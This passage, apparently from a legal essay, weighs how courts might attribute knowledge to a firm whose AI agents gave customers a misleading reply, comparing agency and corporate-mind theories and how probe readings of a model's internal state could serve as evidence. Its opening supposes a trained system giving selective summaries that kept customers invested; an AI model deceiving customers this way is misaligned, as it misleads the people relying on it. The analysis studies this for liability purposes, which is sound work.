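The main difficulty is that a trained system can behave in ways that nobody adopted. The selective summaries may have survived training because they kept customers in the fund, without anyone at the firm noticing. Similarly, a factory that runs a faulty machine for a year has not decided to make faulty goods. Bant's supporters can say that long use amounts to adoption, which is persuasive once somebody has seen what the system does. But a court could then infer that person's knowledge in the ordinary way, without Bant's theory. The theory also seems better suited to laws against patterns of unfair conduct than to deceit, where the claimant must prove what the speaker believed about one statement.

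In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis worries that companies will escape liability by handing decisions to algorithms instead of employees. He draws on the theory of extended cognition, as Perrier later did, to argue that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing information on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. On this view, the software doesn't have to be an agent, because it is part of the company's own mind.

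That would make imputation unnecessary in version E. But a firm's servers hold far more than any person or system in the firm is using at a given time, and *Sullivan* counts against treating everything a company has stored as knowledge. Diamantis says "sometimes", so a court would need to know when. It could require that the information was active when the company made the statement, but that wouldn't settle version E, where the suspension was active in one agent and absent from the other. Calling both agents parts of one corporate mind mostly changes which precedent applies. The closer precedent would be the case of William Derry, a single person who possessed a fact, spoke without thinking of it and was not liable, rather than that of Strain and his estate agent.

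### What a probe reading would prove

The readings in version E would have different uses under these rules. The table is based on the assumptions that a court accepts a model's state as knowledge wherever the rule allows it, and that the reading agent did not deceive the writing agent.

| Rule or theory | Whose state of mind counts | What the readings of 0.05 and 0.93 would prove |
|---|---|---|
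| Restatement of Agency, section 5.03 | An agent's, if the fact is material to its duties | Nothing while software cannot be an agent; otherwise, that the firm had notice of the suspension |
| *Quoine* | The programmer's or operator's | Nothing, unless one of them saw the readings before the reply went out |
| *Armstrong* | That of one person who knows both the fact and the statement | The 0.93 helps the firm, because the agent that spoke believed what it said |
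| *Bank of New England* | All the employees', added together | The 0.05 supplies the missing fact, if software counts as staff |
| *Southland* | That of anyone who made, approved or supplied material for the statement | The 0.05 counts, if supplying the summary makes the reading agent a contributor |
| Bant's systems intentionality | The company's, as its systems reveal it | Little alone; many similar pairs would show how the system regularly works |
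| Diamantis's extended corporate mind | The company's, including its software | That the information was active in the firm's extended mind, though not where the reply was composed |

Pooling also makes a false alarm more likely. If any agent's state can count, the claimant's expert can probe every agent that worked on the reply and rely on any reading that marks it as false. Suppose 20 agents were involved, all of them represented the reply as true, and the probe has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If the probe's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it is still about 18 percent. Searching through the 40 layers of one model creates the same problem, although the chance of a false flag would rise more slowly because neighboring layers tend to give similar readings. The expert should therefore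 have to name the agent and layer she will test before she looks at any readings. *Southland* would limit her choice to agents that wrote the reply or supplied material for it.
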